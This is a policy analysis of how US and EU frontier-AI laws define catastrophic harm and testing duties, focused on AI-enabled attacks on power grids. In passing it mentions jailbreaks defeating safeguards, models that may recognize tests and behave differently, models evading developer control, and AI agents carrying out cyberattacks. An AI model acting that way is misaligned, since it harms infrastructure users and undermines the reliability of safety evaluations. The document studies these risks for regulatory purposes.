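The template's example, whether a model can raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, is also out of date. By March 2026, AISI was reporting that the best models frequently completed apprentice-level tasks and occasionally completed tasks that require ten years of experience. The template begins with the easiest ways to cause harm, so a developer cannot use its general argument for a model that can manage those.

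A developer could still make a narrower claim, such as that its model can break into an office network but can't plan a cascading blackout. Supporting that claim would require a test of blackout planning, which AISI's ranges don't provide.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a developer could argue once its model has a dangerous ability. The developer gives testers a list of harmful requests and measures how long they need to get each one past the safeguards, then adds the time an attacker would lose to banned accounts. A mathematical model then estimates how many attackers would persist, how many would succeed, and how much the AI model adds to the existing risk.

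Suppose a beginner needs 200 hours to prepare an attack alone and 80 hours with a model that has no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes 150 hours, an attack using the model takes 230 hours in total, so the beginner has no reason to use it. If someone then posts a working jailbreak online, getting past the safeguards may take anyone only a few minutes.

Clymer and colleagues therefore make the argument depend on continued work. The developer keeps paying people to look for new jailbreaks, updates its estimate of the risk, and repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the risk passes a set limit. Their example allows one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. The developer must also show that the risk would stay acceptable during that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, which is hard to do for a model that can attack industrial controllers.

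Their example still includes a claim that the model is unable to cause severe harm. They assume that the model is dangerous only because it could help beginners, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A developer worried about attacks on a power grid would need separate arguments about foreign intelligence services and about models that attack without being asked. The argument also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers, which may not hold if the model can recognize tests.

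### What a law can reasonably ask

No developer could comply with a law requiring proof that a model could never cause severe harm. But if the law accepted any failed attack as proof, developers would have a reason to test as little as possible, since fewer tests would produce fewer signs of danger.

"Show that the model cannot" could workably be read to mean that a competent and determined search, at least as thorough as the attackers the law is meant to stop could manage, found no ability above a stated level. The developer would have to name the harm and the type of attacker, report the number of attempts, the computing budget and any cheating, and give a date or event after which the finding lapses. This rewards thorough testing, because a developer needs about 300 runs without a success to rule out a success rate above 1 percent, while ten such runs would rule out only rates above 26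 percent.

For a model that has already completed such attacks, the law would instead have to require evidence of how long skilled people needed to defeat its safeguards and how quickly the developer can respond when someone does. Whether the safeguards are adequate depends on the developer's conduct as much as on the model, and this can change at any time after release.

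## Which harms does the law tell developers to test for?

Under the main US laws, developers must look for a few kinds of event, including cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack on a power grid can qualify, but the definitions in California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act don't mention power grids or critical infrastructure. Whether a blackout counts depends on who directed the attack, whether it was one incident or several, and how much of the cost is damage to property.

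### The definitions

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text of the vetoed bill, lists four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight
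- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". SB 53 set one, doubled the dollar figure and dropped the fourth category. It also stopped treating infrastructure separately. In AGORA's copy of the act, a cyberattack can count whether the target is a utility or a bank.

New York later changed its definition to match California's. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced those figures with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

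The FRONTIER Act copies most of SB 53's definition but also covers help with a "cyber weapon". Representative Lori Trahan is reportedly rewriting the bill, but none of the changes described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) would affect this definition.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53's, and the company's draft bill, leaked in October, uses the same figures. CNA reports that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on overriding state laws, but *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions no change to the figures.

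The EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk", meaning harm from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code lists "cyber offence" as a systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the high thresholds in US bills with the EU's broader approach, which includes disruption of infrastructure.

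| Law or bill | Amount of harm | Cyberattacks covered | Link to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | A model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so | "Caused or materially enabled" by the model |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident | A model conducts a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | A foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" |
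| RAISE Act, 2025 version | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No separate clause; covers serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Caused or materially enabled by the developer's activities |
| RAISE Act, final version | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as SB 53, but a fall in the value of equity doesn't count | Much the same as SB 53, plus help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available | Same as SB 53 |
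| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Cyberattacks; press reports don't discuss human oversight | A foreseeable and imminent risk |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No figure | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, that the model makes easier or more damaging | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |

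Among the California and federal texts in the table, only SB 1047 defines critical infrastructure. EU law also has a definition, which covers facilities and networks necessary to provide an essential service. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "cyberattack".

### What the linking words mean

#### "Materially contribute"

SB 53 covers a harm only if the developer's activities, such as training or deploying the model, materially contribute to the deaths or damage, and the model itself does one of the things the act lists.

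The act doesn't define "materially". In ordinary legal usage, a material contribution makes a real difference but doesn't have to be the main cause. A model that translated the attackers' ransom note probably wouldn't have contributed materially to a blackout, while one that identified which controllers to attack probably would have.

SB 1047's phrase "materially enabled" may be harder to satisfy. Suppose expert hackers could have caused the same blackout without the model, but would have needed twice as long. The model contributed to the attack, but its developer could argue that the model didn't enable it.

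New York's 2025 version had an extra rule for harm inflicted by another person. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's act was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented that act. This would have given developers a strong defence after most attacks by criminals.

#### "Foreseeable" and "material" risk

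SB 53 defines a risk, so developers have to apply the definition before any harm happens. "Foreseeable" refers to what a developer could anticipate, even if it didn't. If several companies have found that their models can take over simulated controllers, the developer of a similar model can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable just because it ran no tests.

A "material" risk is more than a remote possibility, but SB 53 sets no minimum probability. Developers might disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a regional blackout is material.

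Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to be imminent before the government can block a model. This condition is hard to apply to tests before release, which can show what a model can do but rarely that someone is about to use it that way.

#### "Single incident"

SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all require the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act explains where one incident ends and another begins. If a model attacks 20 utilities in the same hour as part of one plan, a court could reasonably call that a single incident. Twenty attacks over six months would be harder to treat as one incident.

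SB 1047 avoided much of this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June 2026 federal discussion draft, also leaves out the single-incident requirement.

#### Publicly available information

SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude harm that comes from information people could get elsewhere. SB 1047 applied this exclusion only if "an ordinary person" had reasonable access to the information. SB 53 has no such condition, so a developer could argue that an obscure engineering paper is publicly accessible even if few people could find it.

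But SB 53 is stricter about the other source, which can't be any foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose model. SB 1047 ruled out only the models it covered and copies or modified versions of them. SB 53 therefore stops developers from excusing a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gave the same one, which SB 1047 would have allowed if that model fell below the bill's threshold.

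The exclusion covers only the information a model outputs, not its actions. If a controller's manual is public, a model that merely repeats it falls within the exclusion, but the exclusion doesn't apply when the model uses the manual to break into the controller. Attack code written for one particular plant probably falls outside it too, because nobody could find substantially similar code online. To apply the exclusion, testers have to compare the model's answers with what a person could find without an AI model.

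### When a blackout reaches the threshold

Economists use the term "value of lost load" for the cost of electricity that customers want but don't receive. Suppose this value is $10,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and an attack cuts off 1 gigawatt of demand, roughly the average use of 700,000 Americans and the businesses that serve them. The outage would leave 24,000 MWh undelivered each day, at a cost of $240 million. The total cost would pass SB 1047's $500 million threshold after 50 hours and SB 53's $1 billion threshold after 100 hours.

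The result depends heavily on the assumed value. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the US Midwest, long used $3,500 per MWh, while a 2024 study for the Texas grid operator estimated about $35,000.

| Assumed cost per MWh | Time to reach $500 million | Time to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | 143 hours | 286 hours |
| $10,000 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| $35,000 | 14 hours | 29 hours |

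These figures also assume that every hour costs the same, but a factory may lose most of a day's production in the first few minutes, and food in a freezer may not spoil until the second day.

On the same assumptions, the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine was far below either threshold. Six hours without power would have cost about $15 million if each of the 250,000 people affected had been using a full kilowatt, which is a high estimate.

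#### Does lost output count as property?

The value of lost load includes lost production and sales, but SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". Burnt-out equipment and spoiled food clearly qualify. Lost sales are less certain to qualify, because courts usually distinguish purely financial losses from property damage.

Financial losses from a blackout might count under SB 53 because it includes intangible property. A business might argue that its contracts are property that lost value in the blackout. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives this argument some support. It expressly excludes a fall in the value of equity, which would be unnecessary if "property" plainly excluded all financial losses. But legislators often add exclusions just to remove doubt, so this one doesn't settle whether financial losses count.

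Lost output fits more easily into SB 1047's infrastructure clause, which refers to "damage" without mentioning property. New York's original text referred to rights in money, which might also have helped victims who had lost only income.

If only a quarter of the outage's cost counted as property damage, the outage in the example would have to last 400 hours, or almost 17 days, to cause $1 billion in property damage. Few operators would need that long to restore power unless the attackers had destroyed equipment.

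A blackout might reach the casualty threshold before the property damage threshold. Researchers attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout, which lasted just over a day there. A developer that considers only property damage could therefore miss the more likely way for a grid attack to qualify under the law.

### Three attacks under each definition

In one hypothetical case, a criminal group uses a model to cut off 1 gigawatt of power for five days, at a cost of $1.2 billion. In a second, the model does the same thing on its own. In a third, the model again acts on its own but causes 40 separate outages over several months, each costing $30 million, for the same total. Nobody dies in any of these cases, and the whole cost counts as damage.

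| Law or bill | Criminals use the model | The model acts alone | Forty small outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered if the model attacked or gave precise instructions | Covered | Covered as a series |
| SB 53 | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Probably not covered | Covered | Possibly covered |
| RAISE Act, final version | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
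| FRONTIER Act | Covered if the model helped with a "cyber weapon" | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear | Covered if the danger was imminent | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

#### The gap for attacks that people direct

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that criminals direct step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much the model helped.

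The attack doesn't fit SB 53's third category, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. A model that follows criminals' instructions isn't evading its user's control. The criminals may have got around the developer's safeguards, but the model itself didn't evade the developer's control.

A better argument relies on the word "meaningful". In the 2025 espionage campaign that relied on Claude, people spent only minutes checking hours of the model's work. A court might decide that this wasn't meaningful oversight. SB 53's legislative findings also refer to "malicious uses" and AI-enabled hacking, which suggests that legislators were worried about human attackers. Findings can help a court interpret unclear words, but they can't easily override an express condition in the definition.

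The gap matters because the strongest evidence of AI-assisted hacking involves people who direct the model. A developer could apparently comply with SB 53 without measuring how much its model would help a human hacker attack a power grid. OpenAI already considers such attackers in its tests, which goes beyond the state's definition.

The FRONTIER Act closes part of this gap by covering help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", even when a person directs the attack. The bill doesn't define the term. Software designed to damage controllers would presumably qualify, but many attacks need nothing so specialized. The attackers who stopped a turbine in Poland, for example, relied on a factory-set password. If a model had shown them how to do this, its developer could argue that no weapon was involved and that the password was publicly available.

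SB 1047's clause fits that attack better, because it would have covered precise instructions for a cyberattack on infrastructure whether or not the attackers used a weapon. But it could have missed a model that gave useful advice on choosing targets without explaining exactly how to attack them.

#### Many small outages

The forty outages do as much damage as the five-day blackout, but SB 53 probably doesn't cover them, because the damage must come from a single incident and no one outage comes near $1 billion. A developer might therefore put little effort into testing whether its model can attack small utilities repeatedly, even though they often have the weakest security.

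SB 1047 would have added the outages together if they formed a series. It is less clear whether it would have done so if forty unconnected gangs had each used the same model once. The EU's code fits this case better because it refers to a model making attacks easier for malicious people and increasing the scale of their operations.

### The case for and against high thresholds

Developers know which dangers they have to consider when the law defines harm with a number. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a federal proposal that leaves "severe risk" undefined even though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

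High thresholds also keep the law and developers focused on the worst dangers. Criminals have long used ordinary software to steal money and lock companies out of their computers, so a law covering every model that could contribute to $1 million in damage would apply to nearly all capable models. If every state uses the same figures, a developer can run one set of tests for all of them.

But testers on a cyber range have to estimate whether an attack would cause $1 billion in damage. They can see whether a model opens a simulated breaker, but not how many real customers would lose power or for how long. In the 1-gigawatt example, the same attack does $480 million in damage if engineers restore power in two days and $1.2 billion if they need five. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so whether it crosses a damage threshold depends partly on how quickly a utility can make repairs.

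*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, finds that no incident recently disclosed by a leading AI company had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Supporters of high thresholds can take this as a sign that the law won't burden companies with minor events. Critics can reply that a dangerous model may cause many smaller attacks before one that meets the threshold, and that these are useful warnings.

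The figures will also be hard to revise. California's annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not those for deaths and damage. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. SB 1047 would at least have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation.

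Legislators could instead define the ability that worries them. An AI incident-reporting bill in the House of Representatives (2026) refers to capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on industrial systems or critical infrastructure. The clause requires a serious risk to national security or public safety, but it sets no threshold for deaths or damage. This definition is much closer to what testers can measure, and it covers attacks that people direct. Developers would still disagree about how serious a risk has to be.

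A law can use different definitions for different purposes. The FRONTIER Act already does so for incidents. Under that act, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over its model can count as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires death or bodily injury in both cases. A testing rule could similarly require developers to test for a model's ability to disrupt industrial systems, and reserve the $1 billion threshold for decisions with heavier consequences, such as whether to block a release.

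## What does a duty of reasonable care to test demand?

A developer that owes a duty of reasonable care must test its model as thoroughly as a sensible company in the same position would, given the likelihood and severity of the possible harm. The duty doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI notes. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, remains the fullest attempt to write a duty of care for AI developers into US law.

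### What SB 1047 would have required

#### Before training

Under the final text from the California Legislature, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff would have had to take responsibility for the protocol. The public would have received a redacted copy, and California's Attorney General could have seen the full one.

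When a developer writes its testing protocol, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The developer could promise to run the model 300 times against a simulated utility and later discover that it should have tested something else. The bill addressed this by requiring developers to review the protocol every year.

The testing procedure also had to cover what people might do to the model after training, such as training it further, connecting it to new tools or removing its safeguards, so a developer couldn't comply by testing only the version its customers would use.

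Developers also had to protect the model against theft, including by well-funded attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. Before shutting it down, they had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure, as it could if a grid operator depended on the model.

#### Before release

After building the model, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after withdrawing the model. Since a model can succeed with a larger computing budget at a task it failed with a smaller one, a useful record would have to include the budget as well as the tasks and scores.

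The developer then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. Traceability would have helped investigators after an attack.

Finally, the developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike most of the other duties, this prohibition depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's effort. A company could have run every sensible test and still had to withhold the model because it found a danger it couldn't fix. Read literally, the prohibition also applied to a company that tested carefully and missed the danger, but a court might have judged the risk by what the company could have known at the time.

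#### After release

Within 30 days of the first release, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance that estimated the harm the model might do and the risk that the protocol wouldn't prevent it. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was following the law and whether its internal controls worked, but would not have had to test the model again.

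The Attorney General could sue over violations, but could collect civil penalties from a developer for bad testing only if the violation had led to injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the computing cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A developer that skipped its tests without causing any such harm or threat would probably have paid no penalty, though a court could still have ordered it to comply.

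To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four things:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risk

None of these was conclusive, so a developer with a weak protocol could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and one with an excellent protocol could still lose in court.

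### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier versions of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced this with "reasonable care", in amendments that drew partly on suggestions from Anthropic.

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high, though not absolute, level of confidence. Under that standard, a developer would have had to show that its model was safe, which is difficult when ten failed attacks in a row can't rule out a success rate of 26 percent. "Reasonable care" applied to the developer's conduct, so a developer that couldn't show its model was safe could still show that it had been careful by running hundreds of attempts, hiring outside testers and fixing the problems they found.

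The change kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so developers would still have had to judge the model itself. Other amendments that month probably mattered more to the companies. Wiener removed the bill's only criminal penalty, for lying in a statement to the state, dropped a plan for a new regulatory agency, and limited the Attorney General's power to collect penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it wasn't certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill and argued that Congress should handle the issue.

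### How negligence works

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, which requires people who carelessly hurt others to compensate them. A victim normally has to prove four things. Suppose a criminal uses a model to black out a city, and the power cut ruins a food company's stock.

- **Duty.** The developer owed the food company some care. Courts usually find a duty to avoid causing foreseeable physical harm, but they are more hesitant when a stranger's crime comes in between.
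- **Breach.** The developer was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, for example because it never tested the model's ability to attack industrial controllers.
- **Cause.** Proper tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or protect it better, and the criminal would then have failed.
- **Damage.** The company lost its stock.

SB 1047 would have settled whether developers owed a duty for the models it covered. It would also have let the state seek a court order over a breach that had not yet caused a blackout. Causation would have remained difficult. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document favourable to the bill, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's help.

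#### The cost formula

Breach is the part that concerns testing, and the best-known method for deciding it comes from a case about a barge. In 1944 the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo, and nobody was aboard to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. He reasoned in 1947 that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

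*B* < *P* × *L*

No precaution works every time, so the right side should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. Suppose that tests and the resulting delay cost $30 million, that a missed danger would cost $10 billion, and that tests catch half of such dangers. If *p* is the chance that the model has such a danger, the tests prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × $10 billion, or *p* × $5 billion. That exceeds $30 million when *p* is above 0.6 percent, or about one model in 167, so a developer that skips the tests above that level is careless.

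The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Cost of tests and delay | Loss from a missed danger | Share of dangers that tests catch | Chance of danger above which tests pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $10 billion | 50% | 0.6% |
| $30 million | $10 billion | 10% | 3% |
| $30 million | $1 billion | 50% | 6% |
| $300 million | $10 billion | 50% | 6% |
| $300 million | $1 billion | 10% | Never |

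The developer can estimate the first column fairly well. A company that expects a new model to earn it an extra $1 billion a year gives up about $2.7 million for each day of delay, so eleven days would account for the whole $30 million. The 2003 blackout offers a rough guide to the loss. But nobody has measured what share of dangerous abilities tests catch, because that would require a list of the ones they missed.

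The chance that a model is dangerous is even harder to estimate. The 0.6 percent threshold holds only if a missed danger always leads to a $10 billion loss. If only one in twenty dangerous models led to such a loss, the tests would be worth their cost only if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 12 percent. The cyberattacks that cut off power in Ukraine caused far smaller losses, so there is no record from which to calculate that one-in-twenty rate. Two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100, leading them to opposite conclusions about the same developer.

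Developers usually have to decide when to stop testing, not whether to test at all. Suppose that a developer's first $30 million of tests would catch 50 percent of dangers, and another $10 million would raise that to 55 percent. The extra tests are worth the money only if the chance of danger is above 2 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, a reasonable developer would run the first $30 million of tests and then stop. To decide whether a company stopped too early, a court would need better estimates of these figures than anyone has.

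Most juries never see the formula. In California, judges using the standard instructions tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The formula still usefully describes what makes a precaution reasonable, and it shows why a cheap screening test is easier to justify than a long delay.

#### Custom and published standards

When the numbers are this uncertain, courts look at what other companies do. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run will have trouble explaining why. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real software, brought in outside companies and studied how the model behaved unsupervised. If a rival released an equally powerful model after testing it only on hacking puzzles for a week, its testing protocol would clearly be inferior under the third of SB 1047's factors.

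But following the custom doesn't always protect a company. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held in 1932 that the owners were liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious and inexpensive precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find AI developers negligent for not testing whether their models could help attack grid equipment, even if no developer ran such tests.

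Courts also consider published standards. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following such guidance would have helped a developer's case but would not have guaranteed a win.

A company's own promises can also help show what reasonable care requires, because they are evidence of what it thought was sensible. Under SB 1047 a developer would have had to implement its protocol as written, so an ambitious promise could have exposed it to liability. Such a rule gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises modest, and if enough companies do so, comparing a developer with the rest of the industry sets a lower standard. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards would have had this effect.

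### The dispute over the bill

Supporters presented SB 1047 as a modest measure. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes reasonable care as an extremely common legal standard that developers already have to meet. On this view, the bill mainly clarified an existing duty. Companies had also promised much of what the bill required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

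The argument is right about the standard of care but understates the other requirements. Ordinary negligence law doesn't make anyone publish a safety protocol, hire an auditor or build a way to shut a product down. It also doesn't usually stop a company from selling a product before the product has hurt anyone. Existing law is also less settled than the summary suggests. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A judgment in that case may show how much a state can do without a special statute.

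#### Vague standards

Opponents complained that developers couldn't know in advance what counted as reasonable care or an unreasonable risk. The summary's explanation doesn't help much, because it defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

Supporters could reply that the law asks the same of drivers, surgeons and engineers, and that a detailed list of tests would be out of date within a year. That is true, but a surgeon can consult thousands of earlier cases and a well-established professional practice, while an AI developer in 2024 had neither. The developer could have reduced the uncertainty by testing more than its competitors did, but this would have done little to reassure it about the release bar.

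#### Open models

Meta and other companies publish their models' weights, and academic researchers and start-ups build on them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would discourage such releases because the original developer could be liable for what others did with its model.

Under the August amendments, anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model, and used enough computing power, would have become the developer of a new model with its own duties. The shutdown requirement would have applied only to copies that the original developer controlled. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that expected strangers to strip out its protections within days would have had to show that the unprotected model was safe enough to publish. Critics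 saw this as a threat to open research. It also fits the risk from a model that can attack industrial controllers, since attackers could use the version without safeguards.

#### Other people's crimes

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody holds the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses rather than the general technology.

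The comparison works for a model that makes no particular difference to the attack, and SB 1047 excluded many such cases. It works less well for a model that finds a way into the utility, writes the attack code and corrects its own mistakes. Negligence law sometimes holds people responsible for failing to guard against a stranger's crime. A landlord who doesn't fix a broken front-door lock after several burglaries may have to compensate the next victim, because he could foresee the crime.

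### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he noted that state agencies were already studying how AI might threaten critical infrastructure. He gave three main reasons for rejecting this bill.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". Supporters could answer that the bill let a state agency change the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency couldn't have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would not have been covered. This weakness is a better argument for widening the bill than for having no duty at all. The narrower law Newsom signed a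 year later also relies on a computing threshold.

His second complaint was that the bill took no account of how people would use a model. It would have applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The complaint makes good sense for malfunction, because a model that runs a substation needs more scrutiny than one that writes advertisements. It makes less sense for misuse, because a hacker can use a model sold for office work to attack a power company.

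Newsom also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. Wiener called it absurd to suggest that the bill lacked this basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom had the stronger point about attacks on infrastructure, because there was little public evidence in 2024 that models could carry them out. By 2026 models had completed simulated attacks on industrial controllers, and this evidence would have supported at least a duty to test for that ability.

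The governor has since changed his position. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, his advisers recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such standards would address the complaint about vagueness better than SB 1047 did, because a developer could check its tests against them before release.

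### What became of the standard

#### New York's release bar

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 contained a similar prohibition. The developer also had to record its tests and put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

The ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53. Two governors had now rejected such a ban, although both accepted that developers should assess the same dangers and disclose what they found.

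#### The Senate's duty of care

The idea returned in Congress in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported, citing Senate aides, that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

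Under a Senate plan described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and sent government auditors to test its products. This would have been a considerable change from ordinary negligence, in which the victim has to prove that the company was careless, usually after the harm. The company would instead have had to show that it was careful whenever the government asked.

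Stan (2026) pointed out in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". It was also unclear whether the duty would cover attacks on a power grid. Cruz described the bill as addressing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats and did not mention cyberattacks.

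Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate.

#### Later proposals

Several proposals since then would give developers more specific instructions. In October Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework under which NIST would write standards for dangers including AI-enabled cyberattacks. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met those standards before it released a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The developer would then have a standard to meet instead of guessing what a court might later find reasonable. The weakness is that NIST would have to know which tests matter and keep the list current.

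*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported that on the same day a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. That approach leaves the details of testing to the companies and relies on the threat of damages.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, but the government could block a release only if the risk was imminent and a judge approved, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, without any official having to act.

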